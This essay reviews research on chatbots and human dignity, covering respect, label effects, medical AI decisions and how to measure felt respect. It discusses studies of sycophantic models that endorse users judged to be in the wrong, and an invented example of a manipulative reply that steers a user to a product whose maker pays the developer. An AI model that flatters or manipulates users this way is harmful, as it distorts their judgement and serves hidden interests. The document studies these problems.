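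Van der Rijt and colleagues argue that respect is only worth having if it is sincere, and that current chatbots cannot be sincere because they have no moral attitudes. Someone who treats a chatbot as a fellow moral agent therefore accepts its authority without being recognised in return, which they consider a form of submission. They compare such users to the Roman senators in the legend of Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula wanted to make consul. Senators who had to heed the horse's "advice" would have debased themselves, because the horse could not recognise them as equals.

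The claim about sincerity is convincing for complaints. If a train company's chatbot gives a passenger a refund and writes "I'm very sorry that this happened", the passenger has the money, but nobody has acknowledged the wrong. Sincerity matters less to the retired engineer, who wanted information about ibuprofen without being patronised. A printed leaflet can patronise its readers or avoid doing so, even though it has no attitude to them.

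Most users seem to agree that chatbots have no feelings. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants described AI empathy as a simulation, and one distinguished displaying empathy from having it. This makes it less likely that users treat a chatbot as an equal. Van der Rijt and colleagues answer that even people who know chatbots have no feelings can slip into treating them as equals, because companies design chatbots to seem human.

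*Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) provides some evidence about the design. Ayad and Mitra sent four language models 690 simulated questions about everyday conflicts, each asking who was in the wrong. No model replied that it could not make a moral judgement, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time. Ayad and Mitra also argue that anyone who asks such a question must assume the model can form moral opinions. That doesn't follow, because a user may only want to know what people usually think about such conflicts.

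Van der Rijt and colleagues accept some uses of chatbots. They consider it harmless to ask for the weather in Oslo, since the question presupposes nothing about the chatbot's attitudes. They object to asking it to revise a work schedule so that one doesn't neglect one's family, because somebody has to judge what counts as neglect. But a person can use the suggested schedule without granting the chatbot any authority, just as a driver can follow a satnav's "scenic route" and leave it if they find it dull.

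The claim that one-sided recognition is degrading is the weakest part of the argument. Carers speak courteously to people with advanced dementia who can no longer hold anyone to account, and this doesn't degrade the carers. Van der Rijt and colleagues could reply that these patients have a moral standing that chatbots lack. But then the user is mistaken about what a chatbot is, and it is unclear why that mistake should amount to submission. Van der Rijt and colleagues also regard an occasional "thank you" to a toaster as harmless make-believe.

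They think being polite to a machine stops being harmless when someone insists on it, for example if an employer required staff to ask the cafeteria fridge nicely to keep their food fresh. This is plausible, but the humiliation comes from the employer, just as it came from Caligula rather than the horse. Their best examples are therefore a stronger objection to companies that leave customers no practical way to reach a person than to customers who are polite to a chatbot.

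Talking to a machine can also protect a person's dignity. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren (2026), in *Is Automated Therapy Dignified?*, apply Killmister's idea that dignity depends partly on living up to one's own standards. Some people would break those standards by telling another human about their mental health, but not by telling a machine. The woman recovering from bladder surgery might also find it easier to describe her symptoms to an assistant than to a nurse. Van der Rijt and colleagues say that benefits such as reduced loneliness cannot justify an offence to dignity, but here the benefit is to dignity itself. That benefit depends on what people tell the machine staying private, however, and Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren cite a study of 578 mental health apps which found that 44% shared personal health information with third parties.

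### Judging the manner instead of the attitude

In *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) judge a system by what it does, and argue that how a user feels treated matters morally whether or not the system can intend offence. This gives an evaluator a reason to prefer a courteous chatbot to an abusive one. If only moral agents could show respect, and therefore contempt, the evaluator would have no such reason. The paper cites research in which people describe machines as rude even when they know nobody meant to be, as when a self-checkout till publicly shames a customer who has failed to scan something.

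They set out three classes of duty: to affirm a person's autonomy, competence and self-worth. The table gives one duty from each class and an example of a breach.

| What the system should affirm | One of the duties | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Do nothing on the user's behalf without permission | The assistant tells the woman's employer about her incontinence |
| Competence | Wait for the user to ask for extra help or explanation | The system explains blood pressure to the engineer |
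| Self-worth | Express regret only if later behaviour bears it out | The system apologises to the man who has had a stroke, then misunderstands him again in the same way |

Under the duty about regret, raters no longer have to judge whether an apology is sincere, and instead consider a question they can answer from the transcript. Van der Rijt and colleagues would still call the apology empty, but the man would at least have a system that stopped making the mistake.

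Alberts and colleagues base the duties on self-determination theory, which holds that people do worse when others undermine their sense of autonomy, competence or connection. Research in education, therapy and other fields supports the theory, but most of it concerns how people treat one another, so it doesn't establish that condescension from a machine does the same damage. Alberts and colleagues also intend the duties as prompts for thinking about context, and warn that developers can easily subvert a checklist.

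One could also trace disrespect by a machine to the people behind it. Alberts and colleagues attribute this view to the philosopher Dina Babushkina, who holds that robots can convey only the attitudes of the humans responsible for them. Alberts and colleagues reply that the view fits language models poorly, because designers cannot fully control what these models write.

People can be responsible for things they do not fully control. If a developer's tests show that a system talks down to older users in 30% of its replies, and the developer releases it unchanged, those users have good reason to think the developer doesn't care how the system treats them. An insult that nobody could have foreseen may not express anyone's contempt, though a rater should still lower the system's score for it. Benchmark results can be evidence of the developer's responsibility as well as the system's conduct,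 because a developer who has seen them can no longer claim ignorance.

### Replies that please people by agreeing with them

Judging a system by how users feel is risky because people like to hear that they are right. AI researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer, on average, in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

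They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds talking with a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, according to an earlier report, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

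The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after an agreeing reply than after a disapproving one, mostly on scales from 1 to 7.

| What people rated | Imagined dispute, reply in varied styles | Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
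| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust in its source | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after a disapproving reply and in 50% after an agreeing one. A warmer, more human style did not significantly change the reply's effect on people's judgement, so agreement seems to have mattered more than tone.

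Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether people felt respected, but the moral trust scale they used includes items on whether the system "is considerate" and "is genuine". A scale of felt respect would have similar items, so a system that agrees with its users would probably score higher on that scale too.

The experiments have no neutral condition, so the gap in ratings may come partly from people disliking a system that condemned them. Cheng and colleagues explain the omission by noting that readers often took neutral replies as approval. It is also unclear whether people in the live chats should have been more willing to apologise, because the researchers had asked for conflicts where fault was ambiguous. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm, since Reddit readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

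More recent studies have added the missing comparisons. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic system with one that presents several views without taking sides and, in two of its studies, also with one that challenges the user. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tests four versions of an AI, from objective to strongly sycophantic, on benchmarks and with users. It cites earlier studies in which more agreement did not always increase trust, because the effect depended on the task and on how the system expressed agreement. An evaluator therefore can't correct for flattery by subtracting a fixed number of points from a score.

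### The same words with a human or an AI label

Ratings can also change when the words stay the same. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) describes an experiment by Rubin and colleagues (2025) in which people shared an emotional experience and received a reply written by a person or an AI. The researchers told them, truthfully or not, which had written it. People perceived less empathy in replies they believed came from an AI, and particularly doubted that the writer shared their feelings or cared about helping. When they had a choice, they were willing to wait a considerable time for a human reply rather than get an AI one immediately.

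Festor and colleagues found a weaker effect. They took 50 pieces of relationship advice by people and 50 by GPT-4, choosing the ones that earlier readers had found most human. In their first experiment, 641 people each rated five pieces on four qualities, under a human label, an AI label or no label. The label made no significant difference, though the average rating for every quality was slightly lower under the AI label than under the human one, whether a person or GPT-4 had written the advice. The labels may have been too easy to miss, since the researchers excluded 288 people who couldn't recall their instructions.

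In the second experiment, with 500 people, the label appeared on every page. Advice labelled as AI now scored lower for quality (3.60 against 3.91 out of 5) and for seeming to share the reader's feelings (3.08 against 3.41). GPT-4's advice still scored higher for quality than the human advice, regardless of the label. Participants in Rubin and colleagues' study read replies to their own troubles, while those in Festor and colleagues' study judged advice to somebody else. This may explain part of the difference in results, because people probably care more about a writer's sincerity when the message is for them.

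Cheng and colleagues' second experiment shows that a label can change how people rate a reply without changing its influence on them. The researchers gave 801 participants AI-written replies and attributed them to either a person or an AI. The human label raised ratings of quality by 0.64 points and moral trust by 1.09, but had no significant effect on how far participants thought they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends.

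If dignity is what the person reports, the lower rating for a sentence labelled as AI-written is correct, because the same sentence was worth less to the reader with that label. Van der Rijt and colleagues could agree, since an apology from a person means something that an apology from a machine cannot. For those who place dignity in observable treatment, the difference in ratings is a bias in the measure. On either view, a developer could raise a felt-respect score by letting users think they were talking to a person, which is a violation under Huang and colleagues' code. An evaluator should therefore tell every user truthfully what they are talking to before comparing systems.

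### Perceived dignity in medical decisions

Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, asked about dignity directly. They gave each of 478 North Americans two or three of 20 short stories in which either a healthcare professional or an "AI healthcare app" made a decision about them. In some stories the decision was a diagnosis, and in others it was whether they would receive a kidney or a ventilator. Participants then answered four questions about how the decision-maker had treated them, including whether it had treated them with dignity. The table shows the average answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

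| Decision | Human decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses a condition | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Finds no condition | 3.55 | 3.14 |
| Gives the patient the kidney or ventilator | 3.55 | 3.37 |
| Refuses it | 3.06 | 2.80 |

For diagnoses, people felt significantly better treated by a human than by an AI, and the outcome made no significant difference. For kidneys and ventilators, the outcome made a significant difference, but whether a human or an AI made the decision did not. One participant who got the resource wrote, "I felt treated with dignity and respect because I got a good result".

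The results for diagnoses are harder to interpret. Formosa and colleagues counted a diagnosis as the good outcome because it explained the patient's symptoms, but some participants were relieved not to have the disease, which could have hidden an effect of the outcome.

A separate scale measured dehumanisation, with questions such as whether the decision-maker treated the person like an object. Participants felt more dehumanised when an AI gave them the kidney or ventilator (3.31 out of 5) than when a human refused it (3.01). So a patient could be pleased with an AI's decision and still feel dehumanised by it, which a survey of satisfaction alone would not detect.

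The stories included nothing the decision-maker said to the patient. In the eye disease story, for instance, a professional or an app examines the eyes, takes a scan, completes a checklist and gives a result. Participants therefore had to infer how respectful the treatment was, mostly from who made the decision and how it turned out. Some declined to. About 8% of the coded comments described the treatment as neither respectful nor disrespectful, or neither fair nor unfair, and one read, "AI has no feelings so there is no dignity or respect involved".

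The study was also done before most people had used conversational AI. Festor and colleagues suggest that people may since have become more used to friendly text from machines, which would help explain their weaker label effects. But getting advice about a breakup is very different from being refused a ventilator, so their results don't show that patients now mind less when an AI makes the decision.

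### Controls that separate respect from flattery

In van der Rijt and colleagues' view, no survey could prove that a chatbot had respected anyone. An evaluator can make the narrower claim that a system treated people as a respectful person would. High ratings from those people support that claim only if the evaluator can show that they didn't give them because the system agreed with them, they liked the outcome, or they mistakenly believed a human was replying.

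Fixed replies can help rule these out. Suppose the engineer is still in pain and tells the system about a plan to double the dose of ibuprofen. An evaluator writes four replies and randomly assigns 200 people to each. They imagine receiving the reply and rate how respected they feel from 1 to 7. The evaluator then tells them that the larger dose would be dangerous, explains what instructions the system had, and asks them to rate the same reply again. The averages in the table are invented.

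| Reply | First rating | Rating after learning the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Frank and courteous: advises against it, says why and suggests a safer painkiller | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Frank and condescending: says the same, then adds that tablets aren't sweets | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agreeable: says that the engineer knows best and the plan sounds sensible | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Pleasing and manipulative: praises the engineer's research, then recommends an expensive gel whose maker pays the developer | 6.0 | 2.4 |

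The two frank replies give the same unwelcome advice, so the 1.8-point gap between them shows that the scale can detect condescension. But both pleasing replies score higher than the frank and courteous one in the first ratings, and only the second ratings reverse that order.

The evaluator should check that the replies differ only as intended. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes using a language model to score agreement and flattery separately, each from 1 to 9. The frank and courteous reply should score low on agreement and near 5 on flattery, which means neither critical nor flattering. If it scored 2 on flattery, people might mark it down for harshness, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that they dislike frankness.

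After the live chats, Cheng and colleagues told participants which kind of model they had used, but do not describe collecting a second set of ratings. They suggest that people's preferences may shift once they can see the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

A lower second rating would not by itself prove that the first was mistaken. People may feel foolish or resent the experiment. The women in Dar es Salaam also answered differently at home than they had in the hospital. The evaluator therefore needs another group to rate the reply twice without learning anything new. If their average for the agreeable reply fell by 0.3, only about 1.6 of the 1.9-point fall in the table would be due to learning the facts.

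It also matters which facts people learn. Formosa and colleagues' participants judged their treatment partly by the outcome, so someone who hears that the dose was dangerous may give even an honest mistake a lower rating. To separate the effect of the danger from that of the manipulation, the evaluator could tell half the group only about the danger and the other half only about the system's instructions. If the second half lowered their rating of the gel reply when they learned who was paying, the cause would be the manipulation rather than the dose.

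Some people might still give the gel reply a 6. Anyone who thinks dignity is whatever a person reports would have to accept that answer, since these people now know the relevant facts. Those who think dignity depends on how people are treated would say the system had manipulated them anyway. The ratings and transcript would not reveal such manipulation, because the payment appears only in the developer's contract with the gel's maker.
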